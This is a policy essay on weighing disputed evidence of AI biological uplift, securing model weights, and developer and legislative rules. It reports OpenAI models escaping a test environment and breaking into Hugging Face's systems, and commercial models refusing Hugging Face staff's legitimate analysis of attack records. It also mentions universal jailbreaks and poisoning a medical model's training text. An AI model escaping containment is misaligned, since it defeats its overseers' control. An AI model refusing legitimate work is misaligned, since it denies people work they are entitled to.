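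The laboratory trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication. Anthropic later released three versions of Mythos in five months. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not be suitable for estimating the worst risk from the newest models, and noted that specialised biology tools had already reduced the kinds of error that hindered their participants.

Results that show no uplift go out of date faster than results that show it. If a 2025 model had clearly helped novices, a more capable model would probably help them too, but a failure to find uplift in 2025 is much weaker evidence about a model released in late 2026. A government that requires proof of uplift for each new model may therefore always be waiting for the next trial.

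Sceptics can answer that people have used this argument since 2023, and that it would let worried researchers dismiss any reassuring result. The forecasts for the laboratory trial support the sceptics, because experts expected AI to more than double the completion rate and it did not. The error is a reason to distrust confident predictions about the next generation of models, but it does not show that uplift is unchanged.

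Quicker tests could shorten the delay. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that the company relied heavily on tests that people have to run. Automated tests can keep up with new releases, but they measure the model's performance, not what a user manages to do with it.

### Novices and trained users

Most public debate is about novices who could not make a weapon without AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Specialists probably gain speed and help with problems outside their field. A government laboratory may gain little relative to what it can already do, but even a small improvement could matter more there, because the laboratory already has the staff and equipment to use it.

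The laboratory trial can't settle this because Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone with much biology experience. Among the participants they did include, they found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect of AI.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A lot of legitimate biology could also support weapons development, so the announcement is weak evidence of hostile intent. It also does not show how much Claude helped.

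The number of potential users matters as much as the uplift each one gets. Peppin and colleagues offer as reassurance estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make a dangerous pathogen. But if another ten million people had some training in biology, and AI brought one in a thousand of them up to that level, the total would rise by a third, to 40,000. A trial of 153 people could not detect so rare an effect. Nearly all of the extra 10,000 would have no wish to hurt anyone, so the added danger would depend on how many did.

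### Hands-on skill and knowledge

Sceptics emphasise tacit knowledge, the bench skill that Kathleen Vogel criticised the NSABB for neglecting in the H5N1 case. Vogel also sat on the laboratory trial's advisory board. Participants in the trial preferred YouTube, which suggests that watching someone work taught them things that a chatbot's text did not.

But the trial also weakens the sceptics' case. Growing cells depends heavily on bench skill, yet more than half the people without AI managed it. Hong and colleagues note that this challenges the assumption that such skills require a mentor. Many more people failed the DNA task, and the models failed there partly because they supplied wrong information. Better models could fix that problem even if users' bench skills did not improve.

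Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis that argues researchers have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier, and shows that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known human virus. This finding is more serious than a high score on a question set because the guidance covers a whole project, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

Machines may eventually do some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI models directed a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do. For now, such equipment is harder to get access to than a chatbot, so automation is more likely to help organised groups than someone working alone.

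### Developers that test their own products

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, though it also took advice from outside evaluators. According to Anthropic, one internal team reviewed the findings of others for Opus 4.6, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision. The company also writes its own thresholds. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the novel weapons threshold since the previous report.

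In-house testing has advantages, because a developer can remove its model's safeguards, test unfinished versions and give its staff months of practice. But the developer's financial stake in a reassuring result may bias its judgement. It may also benefit from an alarming result, which advertises how powerful the model is. Readers therefore can't correct for any bias, because they don't know which result it favours.

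Outside testing is growing, but its coverage is uneven. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. The METR results that Anthropic cites in its summary for Mythos 5.1 concern AI's ability to speed up AI research, so they do not verify the biology findings.

Anthropic appears so often in this evidence partly because it has published more than its competitors. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven leading developers in July 2025, it found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was 18 months old by then. A company that runs no trial has no worrying result to report, so the developer that tests most can look like the most dangerous one in the public record.

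## How current rules tie weight security to biological risk evidence

Under their safety policies, developers may have to protect a model's weights because of a biological test result. Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment: if a model can help people make dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Companies and lawmakers differ on what evidence triggers stricter safeguards and which thieves those safeguards must stop, so the same evidence can lead to very different protection.

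### RAND's five security levels

A promise of strong security means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues addressed this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attack it should probably defeat.

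| Level | Attack it should defeat | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
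| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company can reach the lower levels mainly by buying ordinary security tools and making staff use them. The highest levels take much longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes SL5 attackers as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". A defender cannot repair a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so it has to limit what an intruder can take after getting in. This may mean disconnecting the computers that hold the weights from the internet and vetting the suppliers of every chip. Developers have to plan much of this before they build a data centre. Nevo and colleagues concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

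Far smaller security changes have disrupted research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened the isolation of its research computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of tasks were still on hold weeks later.

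Even under SL5, thieves could instead steal the methods for training a dangerous model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee could pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. These safeguards covered both misuse by customers and theft of the weights.

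Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, so the company began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in expert red-teaming was also more concerning, and some outside testers found it "qualitatively" different from any model they had tried. This evidence did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out the need for it. Anthropic added that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

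Anthropic presented this as a precaution that its policy allowed. But it explained in the same announcement that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Under this rule-out standard, uncertainty about Opus 4 was enough to require the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but under the older, weaker safeguards, because Sonnet 4 had improved less on the biological tests. The company also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed a still higher level, ASL-4, and concluded that it could.

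### Which thieves ASL-3 was meant to stop

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. To access the weights, an employee had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expired automatically. Company devices would run only approved software. About 5 per cent of staff worked on security or closely related tasks.

The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are a large file, a tight limit gives defenders far longer to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but about 93 days at one megabit a second. Anthropic described its first version of the control as preliminary and did not claim that its limits were already that tight.

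ASL-3 covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups of similar ability. The company reasoned that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' capacity to do harm. This is plausible for a state that already has a weapons programme, but any state that stole the weights could pass them on or lose them to someone else.

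Anthropic narrowed the standard further on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. ASL-3 was therefore close to RAND's SL3, but with a large gap in protection against insiders.

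In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them barely changed the risk. The jailbreak argument is reasonable, but the argument about the number of employees is weak because a single employee could post the weights online for everyone. Two-person approval reduces this danger, though Anthropic no longer promised a high level of protection against it.

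### OpenAI's precaution in July 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its equivalent threshold "High" and defines it as meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables a person with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. The fixed date matters because each new model might add little to the one before it, even if together they made a weapon much easier to build. Because the baseline is 2021, a trial comparing AI with today's internet, such as the laboratory trial of 2025, does not quite measure what OpenAI's threshold describes.

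On paper the framework leans towards rule-in. OpenAI runs automated tests with score thresholds set in advance. If a model stays below them, an internal safety group may conclude that it is not High. The group can also order deeper studies, including laboratory trials, and weigh all the evidence. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

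In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. The next month it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December at least some news coverage omitted this caveat. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported simply that the agent "did indeed rate 'high'". A precautionary rating like this is a decision made under uncertainty, so it does not prove that a model gives novices such help.

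Both companies applied stronger safeguards without proof that they were needed. Anthropic's policy required this, but OpenAI's leaders could have waited for clearer evidence without breaking their own rules.

The security that followed is also harder to judge. For High models, OpenAI requires familiar measures such as strict access limits, encryption, continuous monitoring and outside audits. It applies them during development, which is sensible because a model can be stolen before its release. However, the framework refers only to "external and internal adversaries", without naming a RAND level or specifying whether those adversaries include states. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 did give a level, recommending security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that reached its biological threshold. Three leading developers had thus each attached a different security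 requirement to broadly similar findings.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in early December, sets out safeguards for the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds.

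| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significant help with known weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | A strong argument that theft would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-2: a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |

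The recommendations use a rule-out standard, which requires a developer to argue that the danger is absent. Anthropic's own plan is weaker for a model that crosses CB-2. The company believes such a model would probably need protection against state hackers, but it does not commit to providing it. Finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would therefore not oblige Anthropic to improve its protection of the weights.

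Anthropic justifies the split by pointing to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development. How well this argument applies to theft depends on who else has a dangerous model. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing one and a 50 per cent chance of stealing the other. If the better-protected developer cuts its risk to 1 per cent, the chance that the thief gets at least one model falls only from 55 to 50.5 per cent. If that developer is the only one with such a model, the same improvement cuts the chance from 10 to 1 per cent.

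The policy commits Anthropic, when it is clearly ahead, to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this commitment applies only to models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research, so a lead in biology alone would not trigger it.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still judge the evidence. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from its public report. Anthropic could therefore judge a disputed biological finding without outside review.

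Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires. In November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

### OpenAI's shift from biology to hacking

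OpenAI's strictest security now follows from a finding about hacking rather than biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for hacking. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and required its tightest controls for work on Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI had again acted before it was sure, and it compared its approach with the steps it took on biology in June 2025.

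This could make the dispute about biology less important for some models. A model's weights contain both its knowledge of viruses and its skill at hacking, so security that OpenAI introduces because of one also protects the other. But many of the new controls aim to stop the model from escaping, and a developer can do that well and still leave the weights exposed to a dishonest employee. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. The 2025 version also requires a halt at the Critical level for biology, but does not specify what security would allow work to resume.

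### Europe, California and New York

Companies adopt these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them. None of the laws that apply to them sets a RAND security level.

| Rule | Weight security | Who judges the biological evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer sets a goal, which must cover outside non-state attackers and insiders | The developer, supervised by the European Commission's AI Office | Leans towards rule-out |
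| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes its own practices | The developer | Neither; the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer publishes its own practices | The developer, overseen by a new state office | Neither; the developer chooses |

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer may try to show otherwise. The duty to protect the weights can therefore apply without a finding of biological risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those who follow it must assess the risk of biological weapons, among others, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing for uncertainty.

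Unlike OpenAI's framework, the code requires developers to name the attackers they intend to stop. Every developer must address insider threats, but it must address states only if it expects them to attack. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest of them must publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and how they secure unreleased weights. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. These fines make the frameworks enforceable but also give companies a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promised only "appropriate"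 security might avoid the fine it could face if it promised SL4 and reached only SL3.

Both leading developers keep their safety policies somewhat separate from their legal documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to cover the Californian and European rules, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. This separation may be ordinary legal caution, but it could mean that the law does not cover some of their more ambitious commitments.

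The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It called for safeguards that accounted for sophisticated attackers and would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

### Federal proposals

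Several bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in December 2026, but Congress had not enacted a federal standard for weight security. To prevent theft, when a bill requires a model to be reviewed matters as much as the standard of evidence it sets. If a regulator examines a model only before release, even a strict rule-out test comes too late to prevent theft of the weights during training or internal use.

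The developers have asked for outside rules. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. California's law gives nobody the power to judge such arguments. A developer there can publish a biological threshold, decide that its model falls below it and choose its security accordingly, without outside approval.

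## Where the comparison between pathogen research and model weights holds and fails

For years, writers on AI policy have looked to biology for guidance. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) urged policymakers to learn from how governments had handled other dual-use technologies, including their poor regulations, and to ask which problems were unique to AI. Which problems are unique depends on the part of biology being compared. A model's weights resemble a virus paper because anyone who obtains them can copy them, but they also resemble a sample in a laboratory freezer because their owner can keep them locked up and still use them every day.

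### Published comparisons

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) rewrites for AI each of the seven kinds of experimental effect that the NSABB listed in 2007. For example, the category for changing which hosts a virus can infect becomes a fall in cost that lets more people misuse a model. Several of these translations are closer to metaphors than tests, because almost any cheap and capable language model would meet them. The paper concludes that powerful generative AI research in general should count as DURC, but a developer can't use so broad a category to decide which weights to guard.

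They acknowledged that the biology rules were also vaguely worded. Official guidance had asked scientists to consider harms that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard few could apply to their daily work. They still thought the DURC label would have political value as a sign that society took the technology seriously.

In 2025 Pannu and Inglesby took a narrower approach, using biologists' long debate about dangerous experiments to identify the AI abilities that deserve most concern. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, then proposed restricting a small part of the new biological data that developers might use to train models. They wanted to avoid four faults of US pathogen oversight. Their rules would replace phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" with objective criteria, and a neutral board, rather than funders, would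 oversee them. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them, and private laboratories would also have to comply.

A neutral judge, a deadline and equal coverage would be just as useful in a rule on weight security. Objective criteria are harder to write for weights. A regulator can define pathogen data by virus family, measured trait and quantity, all of which a laboratory knows before it starts work. The danger of a set of weights depends on what the model can help people do, and experts disagree about how to measure that.

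*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) uses a different precedent, the Federal Select Agent Program, which is the US licensing scheme for laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. The program requires background checks, a plan to prevent theft and regular inspections, so it is the part of pathogen oversight that most resembles weight security.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against borrowing arguments carelessly from other fields. They found that AI researchers were defending publication with arguments from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps because the software's maker can fix it within weeks. By contrast, some viruses have no vaccine decades after their discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that each field needs rules suited to its own defences.

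The political commentator Joe Borelli compared the two fields in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He wanted companies to report AI incidents but opposed a ban like the one on gain-of-function research. His argument assumes that this research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which scientists still dispute. The comparison is more useful without that assumption, because the United States had to make decisions about such virus experiments long before COVID-19.

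### What the two cases share

Nobody can take back a published virus paper or stolen weights, and recipients can easily pass such information on, as Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access*. But publishing the H5N1 methods made them available to everyone at once, whereas stolen weights initially reach fewer people, and the thief might keep them, sell them or post them online.

In both fields, the people who know most about the danger also have a stake in the decision. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that the virologists who had argued most forcefully for their research were sidelined as the government prepared to ban it. AI developers have more mixed interests. The cost of security gives them a reason to play down the danger, but Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that keeping a model private also protects a company's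 subscription revenue, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

AI workers have also asked for limits on their own industry. Borelli reports that 1,370 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that AI might develop faster than people could understand or control it. The warning is more credible because it appears to go against their employers' interests, but it concerned control of AI systems, so it does not settle how much a thief could do in biology with a stolen model.

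Secrecy is also a problem in both cases. The NSABB had to take a classified briefing largely on trust. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that tests for the most dangerous AI abilities should also be kept from the public, because developers could train models to pass them and malicious people could learn from them. These are good reasons for secrecy, but it makes the public record hard to interpret. If the published evidence of danger is limited, the danger may be small, or the developer may have withheld the most worrying results.

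### The open-weight counterfactual

The value of a restriction depends on what an attacker could obtain without breaking it. In the virus dispute, that meant methods scientists had already published, which Gryphon treated as a risk already realised. For model weights, it mainly means open-weight models. Commey cites tests of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, the institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The gap in biology could be different.

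Commey offers a simple way to calculate how much time a restriction gains. Suppose an attacker could get a capability by stealing a model, downloading an equivalent one or building one, and that each route has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

average wait = 1 ÷ (rate of theft + rate of all other routes).

Perfect weight security eliminates only the risk of theft. The table uses an assumed theft rate of 0.5 a year, which means that theft alone would take two years on average.

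| Average wait by other routes | Average wait if theft is also possible | Delay gained from perfect security |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 years | 1 year 8 months | 8 years 4 months |

If open-weight models are about six months behind, perfect security delays this attacker by only about five weeks. This estimate assumes constant rates, which is a simplification, and the true delay could be longer because a thief might take the weights months before the developer releases the model. Still, expensive security is harder to justify on weak evidence when an open-weight equivalent is close, because the benefit is small even if the danger is real. When a closed model is years ahead, the same evidence supports a much stronger requirement.

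A model that anyone can download may still be hard to use. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. Someone who stole a model of similar size would face the same obstacle. Smaller, specialised biology tools are often easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Securing the weights of a general-purpose model would not restrict access to these tools.

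Shevlane and Dafoe object to one version of the counterfactual argument, in which researchers justify publishing dangerous work by saying that someone else soon will. Each researcher can then use the others as an excuse. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for developers that a single government can regulate, because one rule can bind them all. It doesn't help with foreign developers, which can publish their weights whatever the US government decides. When a US regulator considers whether weights would be published anyway, it should therefore count only what foreign companies would publish despite the rule.

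### Securing a model while people use it

The NSABB could not make redaction work for the H5N1 papers. Shevlane explains that it is difficult to share only part of a body of practical knowledge, because users learn either too little to use it or enough to use it for any purpose. In his example from AI, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could find substitutes for the missing code online.

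An AI developer has an option that the board lacked, because a model is a tool as well as information. The developer can keep the weights private, let millions of people use the model over the internet, and withdraw an ability that proves dangerous. Other scientists cannot use a research method that is withheld from them.

Remote access makes it easier to justify restricting model weights on weak evidence, because a mistaken restriction then sacrifices less benefit. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit lost to a needless restriction, restriction is justified when the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If remote access preserves nine tenths of that benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent.

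The advantage disappears if the developer wants to publish its weights, because a rule that requires the developer to guard them then amounts to a ban on publication. Hospitals, universities and companies that planned to run their own copies would lose out, much as scientists do when a journal withholds a method. In that case, justifying the rule should require stronger evidence.

Models available only through remote access can also refuse legitimate requests. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. According to Commey, those models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. A vaccine researcher could face similar refusals when asking about a dangerous virus.

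### Federal grants and private companies

The 2014 funding pause worked mainly through federal grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the leading AI developers rely on private money, so the government would generally need a law to restrain them. The government can attach conditions to a grant on fairly weak evidence, because the applicant is free to decline the money, but it may have to defend a law in court. This makes it harder to act on a disputed finding when developers are privately funded.

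The Select Agent Program, which binds private laboratories too, shows that such a law is possible. Officials suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. From 2014 to 2021 they received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty needed it, and officials refused eight of those. These figures show that officials use their powers. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also take them as evidence that the scheme reduces risk, but the figures don't measure how many accidents or thefts it has prevented.

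The scheme is a better precedent for the security measures themselves than for imposing them when evidence is weak. It covers agents that scientists already know to be dangerous, and the government did not extend it to laboratories that merely possess these agents until after the terrorist attacks of 2001. It largely leaves out pathogens that someone might engineer in the future.

Canada's system is a closer match to the problem of disputed evidence. To get a licence, laboratories that work with human pathogens must assess the risks of their planned research, including the risks of engineered pathogens that are not on any list. The agents under the tightest security account for only 0.2 per cent of the regulated work. Canada can therefore require every laboratory to assess its risks without requiring all of them to pay for the strongest protection.

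### Models that change every few months

A journal's decision to publish a paper is final. AI models often change before good evidence about them arrives, but new models also give a regulator regular chances to correct a mistake, by relaxing a security requirement if tests of a newer model are reassuring. The delay in evidence and the chance to correct mistakes both support acting early on weak evidence, provided that the requirement is temporary.

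Frequent releases also create more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, and a developer releases three harmless models a year. The chance of at least one false alarm within three years is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent.

If a requirement never expires, a single false alarm could burden every later model. A permanent rule for AI models is therefore harder to justify on weak evidence than a one-off decision about a research paper. Permanent rules can also become outdated. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a World Health Organization warning that lists of dangerous agents quickly fall behind technology. For the same reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want their proposed board to revisit its rules regularly.

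### Keeping weights from states

The H5N1 papers could have reached anyone, so the NSABB had to consider every possible reader. A rule on weight security is meant to stop people who could steal the weights or get them from a thief. But much of the research on uplift measures how far AI helps novices, who are unlikely to break into a leading AI company and would benefit from a theft only if the thief shared the weights. If the chance of a theft is 20 per cent, and one thief in ten would make the weights public, the chance that novices obtain them this way is 2 per cent.

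States are the most capable of stealing model weights, but they may have the least to gain from them in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves. A state with an established weapons programme could probably discover the knowledge itself. Commey adds that if a state already has an adequate substitute for a model, restricting the model does not reduce what the state can do.

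Security against the most capable states is by far the most expensive kind, so weak evidence of biological uplift is a poor justification for it, even though a state might leak what it steals. The same evidence more easily justifies protection against criminals and dishonest employees, who cost less to defend against and might gain more from the weights than a state would. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a restriction only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others have less access to talent and computing power. They note that weights are especially useful to people who could not afford to train a model.

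### What a mistaken requirement would cost

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that experts had exaggerated the danger of chatbots and that policymakers should beware of regulating too early. Models have since improved so much that Anthropic treats its strongest ones as able to help people make known weapons. But ITIF had a point about the harm of a false alarm, because a strict requirement in 2023 would have burdened models that soon afterwards showed no significant uplift in trials.

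Tighter security can slow research. OpenAI reported serious delays after it tightened security in 2026, and biologists have made similar complaints. In surveys of researchers working with select agents in 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20 per cent said the rules affected their collaborations. An official at one laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that a colleague expected to wait a year for registration. But a later review of the literature found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back research overall, and complaints about delay don't show how many discoveries security prevents.

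Strict security can also reduce outside scrutiny. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct independent safety research, international cooperation and preparation for epidemics. Losing independent research is a particular problem because outside researchers might be the ones to discover that a security requirement was unnecessary.

Shevlane suggests ways to limit this loss. Researchers could send the developer a tool for analysing the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to reveal anything that would help someone copy the model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports such programmes for academics but raises the question of how to prevent them from reinforcing existing inequalities between institutions. Developers also have a conflict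 of interest if they choose who may examine their models, so an outside body would be better placed to choose.

Restricting access to weights can also concentrate power in a few companies. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts both this objection and the argument that wide access may speed up work on countermeasures, but suggests that openness may still favour attackers over defenders in biology. That is plausible, because a company can distribute a software fix in a day, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture first.

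Shevlane doubts that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. If handcuffs became widely available, he argues, the police would still have the authority to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. He also distinguishes being free to use a model from having a say in how others use it. But keeping the weights private doesn't give the public a say either. Shevlane accepts that for the public to have one, a government or another outside body must help set the terms of access.

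Supporters of stronger security can reply that developers need much of it anyway. Intruders can corrupt a model as well as copy it. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing 0.001 per cent of a medical model's training text with misinformation made its answers more harmful, though the model often still scored normally on standard tests. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and a model that is good at hacking could be dangerous in a thief's hands even if it had no biological knowledge.

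This reduces the cost of being wrong about biology. Suppose the required security costs $100 million a year, and the developer would have spent $80 million of that for other reasons. If the biological finding is wrong, the requirement wastes $20 million a year. The argument is weaker for the most expensive measures, because few companies would disconnect their main computers from the internet just to protect trade secrets. It also applies only to measures that address both dangers. Limiting how fast data can leave a computer, for example, makes theft harder but does not help detect corrupted training text.

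A regulator that relies on these other reasons should state them in the rule. Otherwise, if a study shows that a model provides no biological uplift, officials could remove security that the model still needs because of its hacking ability.

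## Setting a weight-security requirement on a disputed finding: a worked example

Suppose a developer tests a new model before releasing it. Specialists who question the model find its answers worrying, and the developer reports that it cannot rule out serious uplift. An outside group then runs a laboratory trial much like the one in 2025. It finds no significant effect, but the results are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. Suppose also that a law lets a regulator order strong protection for the weights, which US law does not yet do. The regulator can issue the order now, wait for a better trial or decide not to require the protection.

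### The order, part by part

| Part | What the regulator orders | Biology failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Protection is due if the model outscores experts on a named biology test and no trial has put the upper end of its 95 per cent interval for uplift below 2 | The 2017 rules never defined "reasonably anticipated" |
| Interim measure | Quick security controls within 30 days, no publication of the weights, and an immediate start on construction and a larger trial | The 2014 pause stopped experiments without collecting the missing data |
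| Reviewers | Five people whom the regulator chooses and pays, with no income from AI developers | NIH ran the board that judged research NIH had funded |
| Minority view | Each reviewer ranks every option and states what result would change the ranking | Nobody could tell why votes moved in March 2012 |
| Deadline | The reviewers decide nine months after the order | The pause lasted 38 months instead of nine |
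| Default | If officials miss the deadline, construction stops and the quick controls lapse three months later; if the developer caused the delay, everything continues | Officials lost nothing by letting the pause overrun |

The trigger needs both a test score and a trial result. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, leading models have already passed expert baselines in biology. A score alone would therefore catch all of them, and its main use is to exclude weaker models. The limit of 2 is a value judgement, but it gives the developer a standard it can meet. Suppose AI makes no difference and a share *p* of people succeed without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing the model, a trial then needs about

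*n* = 32.6 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

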